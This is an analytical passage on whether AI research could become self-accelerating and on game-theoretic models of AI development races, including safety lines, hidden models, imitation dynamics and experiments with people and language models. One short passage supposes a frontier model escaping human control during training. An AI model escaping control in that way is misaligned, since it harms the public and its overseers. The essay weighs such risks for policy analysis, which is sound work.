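Software progress might accelerate greatly even if compute is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. A year of progress would then take about 12 days, which is an intelligence explosion by the ordinary definition, though not in Whitfill and Wu's sense, because growth has a limit. Anyone who argues that compute will be a bottleneck therefore also has to estimate how fast progress could get before compute limits it.

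### Tasks and data that hold AI back

The derivation of r = 1 assumes full automation, but AI may remain unable to do some research tasks for a long time. Tadepalli drops this assumption and splits the threshold into two conditions, one on efficiency (how much work each chip does on the tasks AI can already perform) and one on capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform at all). Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research effort, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

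Progress eventually stalls if only efficiency or only capability improves. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce never grows.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from how long tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023, the best models' time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combined this trend with the time people took on 96 software and research tasks, and estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. If people were doing half the work, two more doublings would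 leave them with 8%. However, slightly less than half of the growth in time horizons comes from better software, and the rest from more computing power.

The central estimate is 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, redrawing the uncertain inputs each time, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy for a precise figure and come from past rather than current AI development. The model also leaves out experiments, and if AI became much better than any human at choosing research directions, that would be represented only as a gain in efficiency.

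Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning only how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model.

Tadepalli calculates that, at the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion, so a rule with only a small effect on returns could prevent one. But a reduction of that size would have moved the system across the threshold in only about 6% of the simulations, those where efficiency returns fell between 1 and 1.07. These estimates are far too rough to show whether AI research is near enough to the threshold for a small change to matter.

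A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly compensated by letting models attempt problems, checking the answers and training on the successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and programming, and it should work for much of AI research, where a model can try a change and test whether performance improves. It is less promising in biology, where checking an answer may take months in a laboratory. A shortage of data might therefore produce AI that improves very quickly at AI research without becoming equally good at everything else.

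### The sceptical case and the replies

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but thinks this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The economics blogger Noah Smith summarises the main reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). AI can still automate only short pieces of research. Returns are diminishing, so each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign in September 2026 that progress was accelerating.

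Diminishing returns alone don't rule out explosive progress, since they appear in both of Forethought's imaginary cases, including the one that explodes. A sceptic has to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas is growing faster than AI adds research capacity. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. The rising cost matters most if the extra money went on experiments, which AI can't replace as easily as it can replace human researchers.

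Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak is more serious. It draws on a July 2026 model by nine economists, two of whom discussed their results for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable AI model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is what r describes. Chan and colleagues cite the economists' model when they say gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

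These readings may be compatible. Naam describes the loop from current data, gathered while people still do much of the research. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens after AI takes over that work. A gap of five to ten times would close in about two to three years if the loop's strength doubled every year, and in 14 to 20 months if it doubled every six months. Naam's figure is therefore a better argument against an explosion this year than against one in 2029.

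His observation that progress isn't accelerating has held up less well. Smith reports that in November 2026 METR guessed from Anthropic's internal data that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration at the company. But an acceleration doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because progress can also accelerate temporarily when r is below 1.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a different case, which Smith quotes. In 2023 AI was unreliable at arithmetic, and it has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI will improve at AI research in the same way, because AI research also has answers a machine can check and rewards persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities,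 which makes them less productive at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

The comparison with mathematics is a good reason to expect AI to become an excellent researcher, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion. A computer can check a proof with little time or computing power, whereas finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's chips. Patel's argument therefore depends on how much researchers can achieve without large experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

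The evidence on both sides also comes from a small group of researchers. Parker Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, the study of substitution and the economists' model that Naam uses, and Tom Davidson worked on both Forethought's report and the paper by Chan and colleagues. As with the scenarios, agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This is no reason to distrust the researchers, who are unusually frank about how weak their data are.

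More modelling with the same data probably won't settle the question. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much they discover. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, large experiments would matter less and an intelligence explosion would be more likely. Few organisations have enough chips to repeat such a test at the scale of the largest training runs, but a frontier developer could run one and publish the result before handing the rest of its research to AI.

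## Locating the point at which rivals stop holding back

A frontier developer that paused to run such an experiment would worry about what its rivals were doing in the meantime. That worry drives the other main feedback loop in AI development, in which one company's rush makes the others hurry more. Economists have worked out where this loop has thresholds, but so far only in models of very simplified companies.

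Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, first turned the idea that competition erodes safety into a formal model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of safety. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and m, so a low m means that cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity, e, is how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

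m ÷ (e × n)

With m and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero. If they stay fully hostile but each learns its own capability, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model each choose once, and none can see another slow down and respond. The model's formulas give one level of risk for each set of conditions, and that level changes gradually as the conditions do. The model has no tipping point, because that would require rivals who can watch and respond to each other.

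### Two firms and a safety line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and can see each other do it. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing). Its capability is its total development so far. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

A safety line rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and firms that move along it are pacing. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is on or below the line. Above the line, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike, never falls as the distance above the line grows. If a firm pauses above the line, its model stays dangerous until the line catches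 up.

Four quantities decide what the firms do:

- s is the speed of the safety line.
- a is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- b is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than a, so both firms earn more if they advance together.
- h is the effective hazard. The real hazard may vary with distance, and h is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line exactly as attractive as it really is.

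A firm's profit at any moment is e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Development itself costs nothing.

### Three regions

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the safety line. If both switch from pacing to racing, each speeds up by 1 − s. A firm's own extra speed adds (1 − s)a to the growth rate of its profit, its rival's extra speed takes away (1 − s)b, and both firms now face the hazard. Racing together is better for both if

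h < (1 − s)(a − b)

This is the lower cutoff, below which no agreement to pace forever can last, because a firm that races gets at least the payoff from joint racing whatever its rival does.

The upper cutoff comes from a leader whose rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of the line, it gives up (1 − s)a in growth and escapes the hazard. The rival races in either case, so b doesn't matter. The leader gains from slowing down, at least until the rival catches up, if

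h > (1 − s)a

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, a is 2, b is 1 and s is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Which plans are stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

A plan is stable here if neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour while the other sticks to the plan. Economists call such a plan an equilibrium.

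The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so pacing and racing are both stable. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 and racing is worth 1 ÷ (3 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.345. Both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still end up racing.

The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − s)b, the damage done by the rival's extra speed. If firms did not hurt each other by advancing, the middle region would disappear and each firm could decide without considering what the other does. Judging whether an AI race can tip therefore requires an estimate of how much one company's progress harms another.

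### Why slowing down alone fails

Only a firm that is ahead of its rival can reduce the danger by slowing down. If the two are exactly level and one slows down, the other sets the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh therefore put one firm on the safety line and the other 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader paces and the follower races, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time.

If the follower keeps racing once it is level, the leader has to race too. By slowing down, the leader has avoided danger for a short period but lost its lead, and it ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. If the follower instead starts pacing once it is level, the same slowdown leaves the leader with about 0.370.

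The leader therefore loses 1.5% if it trusts a follower that doesn't respond in kind, and gains about 7% if the follower does. On these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will respond in kind, provided that it can tell whether the follower is doing so when they draw level.

Until the follower catches up, the leader can't tell from the follower's speed whether it intends to hold back. Even a follower that plans to hold back will race until it catches up, because a wider gap makes slowing down less attractive to the leader. If an American company slowed down and saw a Chinese rival still going at full speed, it would learn very little about what the rival would do next. Someone who wants to influence the leader therefore has to offer other evidence of the rival's intentions.

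### What a small decision can select

Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A small step by the leader, such as a public commitment or a visible slowdown, can change those expectations, and the resulting racing or pacing then sustains itself. Below the lower cutoff, such steps don't work because both firms earn more by racing and would break any promise to pace. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader will slow down without any promise from its rival.

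The middle region also produces hysteresis, as in the lake that stays murky after the run-off falls. Suppose firms keep doing what they are doing as long as it is stable. If they are racing at a hazard of 0.4 and the hazard slowly rises, they keep racing past 0.5 and stop only at 1. Once they are pacing, they don't start racing again until the hazard falls back to 0.5. Two industries that face the same hazard could therefore behave in opposite ways because of their histories.

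A change in conditions can also tip the race if the firms are close to a cutoff. In the example, speeding up safety work lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace then give up less growth. If the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as a firm crosses the line, raising s from 0.5 to just over 0.55 is enough to make racing unstable. If the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in the example, s has to reach about 0.66. They also show that if the hazard grows slowly enough, racing remains stable however close s gets to 1. Nobody can tell safety funders which of these cases they are in.

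A middle region also appears in models with different rules. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has one when the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find one for two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They call it the world of trust, because both states prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to pause. Finding the middle region in several models is a reason to take it seriously, but doesn't show whether real companies are in it.

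The companies' statements fit the middle region fairly well. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called racing at all costs absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

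Firms in the region where only racing is stable prefer joint racing to joint pacing, so if these people mean what they say, their companies are not in that region. But a company that intended to race anyway would lose nothing by saying the same things. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

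Firms that cooperate do not necessarily cooperate on safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that sufficiently patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns racing, each waiting while the other advances, than by pacing. The first to race goes above the safety line at once, so both firms accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided. A regulator who let AI companies coordinate would have to check that they were coordinating on safety.

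### The point of no return

Under the pacing plan, level firms that are slightly above the safety line pause and wait for it to catch up. The further above it they are, the longer they must wait, giving up growth and remaining in danger the whole time. Once the gap between the frontier and the safety line is large enough, both firms would rather race forever than wait, even if a contract bound them to move together. That threshold is a tipping point in the full sense. The gap is the state variable, and past the threshold it keeps widening because neither firm wants to close it.

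In the worked example, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas place this point about 0.65 units above the line, and two racing firms would reach it in about 1.3 units of time. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 everywhere above the line, the point would be only 0.06 units above the line, and the firms would reach it in 0.12 units of time. Both cases have an effective hazard of 0.9 and the same cutoffs, so we can know which region the firms are in and still know little about how long they have before pacing stops being an option. That time depends on how the hazard grows just above the line, which is probably the hardest part of the hazard to measure.

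The point of no return holds only for firms that care about their own profits and discount the future heavily. With the constant hazard, two firms at that point would have an 89% chance of getting through the wait unharmed, and could then pace safely for as long as they liked. Racing forever makes a disaster certain eventually, but they still choose to race because most of the profits it would destroy are too far in the future to matter to them. A government that also counted the harm to everyone else would usually want to stop them, and a common rule could do so even after the firms had given up on waiting.

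The wait is much more dangerous if the hazard grows with distance. At 0.65 units above the line, only about 7% of such firms would survive until the line caught up. A government that stepped in that late would need a way to make existing models less dangerous as well as stop new ones from being developed.

This result also depends on the assumption that a model remains dangerous after its developer stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that only developing new capability is dangerous, so stopping ends the danger at once. Under this assumption, firms have more reason to stop the further they go. If they trust each other and see each other's decisions immediately, they always stop by a certain level of capability.

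Some of the danger from AI comes from training new models, and some comes from models that already exist. If a company's most capable model might escape human control during training, a pause helps immediately. If criminals have already stolen a copy of the model, the danger continues through the pause, and the company may well argue that it needs a better model to defend against the stolen one. Before relying on a late pause, a decision-maker should ask how much of the danger comes from existing models.

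### Hidden models

So far we have assumed that each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up. But companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by letting each firm hide a model for a fixed time after building it. The model starts to earn money, create danger and be visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

Suppose both firms have promised to pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other break the promise. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of 1 − s for each unit of time before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer detection lag therefore creates a bigger permanent lead and makes cheating more tempting.

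With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a lag of T, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4T)

and pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when T is about 0.61. With a shorter lag, the threat of a race keeps both firms honest. With a longer one, the promise to pace is worthless, even though both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing. At the limit, a cheat's secret lead would raise its own profit by about 84%.

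The limit depends strongly on the hazard. These figures follow from the same formulas, with a constant hazard above the line and a, b, s and the discount rate as before:

| Hazard above the line | Stable if nothing is hidden | Distance at which level firms stop waiting | Longest hidden lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Only racing | They never wait | None |
| 0.6 | Both | 0.02 | 0.09 |
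| 0.75 | Both | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Both | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Only pacing | 0.09 | Any |

Turning these lags into months would be a mistake, because Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and only the pattern applies to real firms. At a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, a profit one unit away is worth 5% of the same profit today. For a firm that discounts at 10% a year, one unit would be 30 years, and 0.61 units would be 18 years.

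The hidden lag also helps to settle whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual name for their problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level firms on the safety line don't face this dilemma as long as they can see everything, because either they both prefer racing or they can sustain pacing. Secrecy creates the dilemma once the lag is too long for pacing to survive.

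A company can therefore make a rival's restraint more likely by revealing its own unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest it could admit outside evaluators such as METR, who would track its internal progress and so shorten the lag. Anthropic has asked for something similar. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes it as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic also wants several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, which is much harder to achieve than restraint between the two firms in the model.

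More transparency does not always help firms stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect each other of being unable to stop. Such firms can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it notices. Quick detection helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreed date more tempting, because a firm can race on briefly, check that its rival has stopped, and only then stop itself.

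In the example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all. An agreed stopping date can work if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and a unilateral stop is worthwhile if detection takes less than about 0.56. Between those two values, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three units to one would therefore make the agreement unworkable without making a unilateral stop worthwhile.

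What the firms learn matters too. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model learn who is ahead, while the firms here learn whether a rival has slowed down. Inspectors might provide most of the benefit of transparency with less of the harm if they confirmed a slowdown without publishing how capable each company's best model is.

Some deals need less inspection. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies one in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Its precedent is the treaty under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so.

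Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works less well than sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard knows this from the start. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard can still rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that knowledge-sharing bargains can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the gap between leader and laggard must be neither too large nor too small.

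### More rivals, disputed risks and safety work that backfires

Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on the assumptions that there are two firms, that they agree about the danger, and that their actions don't affect the pace of safety work. None of these assumptions describes the AI industry well.

Trust becomes harder as the number of firms grows. In the example, slowing down was worthwhile for the leader if there was at least a 17% chance that its one rival would slow down too. If the leader had four rivals and slowing down was worthwhile only when all four did the same, each would have to be about 64% likely to do so, assuming that they decide independently. This is a rough extension because the payoffs would also change, but the required likelihood would probably still rise with the number of rivals. That is a reason to prefer a common rule to separate promises when there are many developers.

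Disagreement about the danger may be worse. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.4 and the other at 0.9. The optimistic firm values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races. The worried firm then faces a rival that always races, and because 0.9 is below the upper cutoff of 1, it races too. The optimistic firm's choice therefore determines what both firms do. Evidence that persuaded the optimistic firm to pace could be worth far more than evidence that raised the worried firm's estimate, unless that estimate rose above 1.

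Both firms also need to know where the safety line is. In the constant-hazard case, the point of no return is so close to the safety line that a small error in locating the line could take the firms past both. Since the firms respond to any breach by racing forever, a single false alarm would end the agreement. False alarms never happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the firms observe each other accurately, though sometimes late. A real agreement would need a milder response to suspected cheating, which would deter cheating less.

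The assumption about safety work matters most for policy. In the model, a pause always helps because the line keeps rising. If researchers can learn to control advanced models only by building and studying them, the line would rise more slowly or stop rising during a pause, and waiting would help much less. If a pause freed staff and chips for safety research, the line would rise faster and pacing would be easier to sustain than in the model.

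Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model learning differently in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The technology is completely safe at the top level, so waiting gives a state a chance to win without risk, but it gives the rival the same chance.

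In this model, making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too. An improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would encourage both states to take that risk, raising the overall chance of disaster.

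This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster safety progress favours pacing. But the two models agree that safety work encourages restraint when it makes waiting more rewarding, and discourages it when it makes recklessness less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard above the line is 0.9, and firms that pace face no danger. If researchers cut that hazard to 0.4 without making the line rise any faster, pacing stops being stable, both firms race, and a disaster becomes certain in the long run. Measures that would limit the damage from an uncontrolled AI are still worth having, especially if companies are already racing, but a funder should not assume that they leave the companies' behaviour unchanged.

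Stafford and colleagues also treat laggards as more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh do. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the frontier creates risk, so a follower that races does no harm, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model any state that deploys carelessly can cause a disaster. A laggard will cut corners if it hates the thought of losing and is just capable enough to win that way. The race can then become safer if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to take that risk. When there is less enmity or the laggard is much weaker, a wide gap is safer than a close race.

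Roussel and colleagues find a related case, which they call subversion. The leading state is far enough ahead and worried enough to pause, and the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake it. The leader's restraint is stable but does not spread, so the decision to pause is not a tipping point. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. This makes the case more persuasive, because it counts against the moratorium they argue for.

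Someone who claims that a pause by one company would start a general slowdown therefore has to show that four conditions hold, besides the danger being great. The rivals must lose enough from one another's progress for their expectations about each other to affect their decisions, and they must consider the danger great enough to prefer joint pacing. The pause must also come before the frontier is too far beyond what safety work can handle, and the rivals must be able to see it soon enough to respond.

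## Checking race models against how people and AI systems play

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model work out their best strategy perfectly and expect their rivals to do the same. Real people often copy whatever seems to work for others. Researchers have tried to account for this difference by simulating players who imitate each other, and by having people and AI systems play a simple race for small prizes.

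### A race in which players copy success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) imagined 100 developers who race in pairs towards a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. (In the last section, s was the speed of the safety line.) Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Now and then, a developer compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy, which is more likely when the difference is bigger.

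When the prize is much larger than what developers earn along the way, it determines almost all of their total earnings. The table shows what each developer earns per round, as a share of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs.

| Pair | A safe developer earns | An unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1/2 | – |
| One of each | 0 | s(1 − p) |
| Both unsafe | – | s(1 − p)/2 |

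Everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation rewards whatever does best against the current mix of rivals. If half of them are safe, a safe developer earns 1/4 on average and an unsafe one earns 3s(1 − p)/4. Safe play then spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between the two limits, all the developers would be better off if none of them skipped safety, but imitation leads them to skip it. Developers who copy their rival's last move don't change the limits, because they have already lost the prize by the time they respond.

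### When a rule would help

Han and colleagues conclude that a safety rule helps only between the two limits. Above 78%, developers come to act safely without one. Below 33%, a rule slows them down and makes them poorer, with little benefit.

The lower limit is too high for a government to use, because it is based only on the developers' own earnings. If a setback also causes the public losses ten times as large as the developers', safety is better overall at any risk above about 3%. The upper limit stays at 78% because the developers still ignore the public's losses, so a rule would help over a much wider range of risks than Han and colleagues suggest.

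More competitors also widen the range. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

In very long races the advice reverses, because earnings along the way matter more than a distant prize. With Han and colleagues' payoffs and no inspections, developers earn more if all are unsafe than if all are safe whenever the risk is below 50%. But the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival beats unsafe play at any risk above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, encouraging risk is therefore better in the model, though again only if nobody else gets hurt. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also points out that most such models assume the winner takes nearly everything, which may not hold if companies share safety tests or profits.

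### How many safe developers are enough

The formulas also imply a tipping point in the share of developers who are safe. If that share is x, safe and unsafe developers earn the same when

x = s(1 − p) ÷ (1 − s(1 − p))

Imitation spreads safe play above this share and unsafe play below it. With s at 1.5, the threshold share is 18% when the risk is 90%, 50% when it is 78%, and 82% when it is 70%. At any risk below 67%, even a population that starts out entirely safe will drift into unsafe play.

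So a temporary rule could have a lasting effect when the risk is between 67% and 78%. The rule would move all developers to safe play, and they would keep playing safe after it ended until chance pushed the share of safe developers back below the threshold. When the risk is between 33% and 67%, developers would go back to cutting corners soon after the rule ended.

A few developers committed to safety might have the same effect as a rule. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated networks in which some developers have far more rivals than others. When they made the best-connected developers always act safely, many of the others began to act safely too. But unequal connections made little difference once the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, so the result depends on well-connected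 developers earning more because they take part in more races. The leading AI companies all compete with one another, which is closer to Han and colleagues' original model than to these networks.

### People racing for £2

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an experiment on how people behave in such a race. They recruited paid participants online and paired them, and each person ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

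Whoever was ahead at the end won £2. Unsafe moves also earned a little more in each round, but they raised the player's own risk of losing everything earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, and one who had made unsafe moves half the time faced half that risk.

When imitation is strong, a version of the model adapted to this game predicts almost constant unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost none well above it. People's play changed much less with risk. After the first round, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Many of them were giving up money, since at 90% two players who were always safe could expect to earn £1.18 each, while two who were always unsafe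 could expect 14p each.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and those who took bigger risks in a separate set of gambles were no more likely to be unsafe in the race. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the model predicted. That group had a different mix of nationalities, and its higher rate of unsafe play was not statistically significant once they adjusted for nationality and other personal differences.

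The imitation model fits the results when imitation is almost random. At the best-fitting value, a player who sees someone else earn £1 more will copy that person's strategy 62% of the time, compared with 50% by pure chance. A model with that much noise can fit many results near the middle of the scale, so the fit is weak support for it.

### What players responded to

The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. They estimated how several factors changed the odds of an unsafe move (the chance of an unsafe move divided by the chance of a safe one).

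| Before the choice | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was unsafe | +0.607 | 1.83 |
| The player was one step further behind | +0.296 | 1.34 |
| The player's own first move was unsafe | +0.217 | 1.24 |

Suppose a player whose own last move was safe is equally likely to play safe or unsafe after the rival plays safe. After the rival plays unsafe, the player's odds of playing unsafe rise from 1 to 1.83, which is a 65% chance. If the player's own last move was unsafe, the same calculation gives about 73%.

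An unsafe reply is therefore about 15 to 23 percentage points more likely after an unsafe move than after a safe one. That corresponds to a loop gain of roughly 0.15 to 0.23, far below the 1 needed for a tipping point, so on average the effect of one reckless move would soon fade. The average may hide a few pairs who consistently copy each other and stay unsafe for the rest of the race. The difference is also only an association, because each player's moves depend on everything both players have done before.

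The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect in the table applies only when both players' last moves were safe, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move, and it reverses for players whose last move was unsafe. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people play less safely.

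### First moves and talk

A player's first move may only reflect what kind of person is playing, and its effect falls just short of statistical significance in the fullest version of the analysis. Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma provide better evidence that first moves matter. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) assumed that payoffs and experience affect only how people play the first round of each game, and that afterwards players respond only to what happened in the previous round. This simple model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated ones.

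If that is right, incentives matter mostly by shaping how a relationship begins, and a company would have more influence over its rivals before they settle into a pattern. But players in these experiments start over in each new game, whereas the leading AI companies have been watching each other for years.

Talking may give players something like a fresh start. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, found that larger groups cooperate less, as the race models predict. When they then let players exchange messages before a game in which lasting cooperation had been below 1%, it rose to 80%. Messages no longer produced lasting cooperation when the payoffs were changed so that cooperation was only barely stable.

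This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model well, since a promise there works only in the regions where pacing can sustain itself. It is probably the most encouraging experimental result for anyone hoping a small decision could slow a race, though it comes from a general cooperation game that didn't involve AI or safety.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their work. A statistical model predicted each player's next move from five pieces of information, and the last column below shows how much its predictions depended on one of them, the rival's last move.

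| Player | Unsafe moves, first five rounds | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, played unsafely at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's average rate of unsafe play almost matches people's, but its choices depend little on what its rival does. Using it to simulate companies would give a realistic amount of unsafe play without the feedback between rivals that makes races worth studying.

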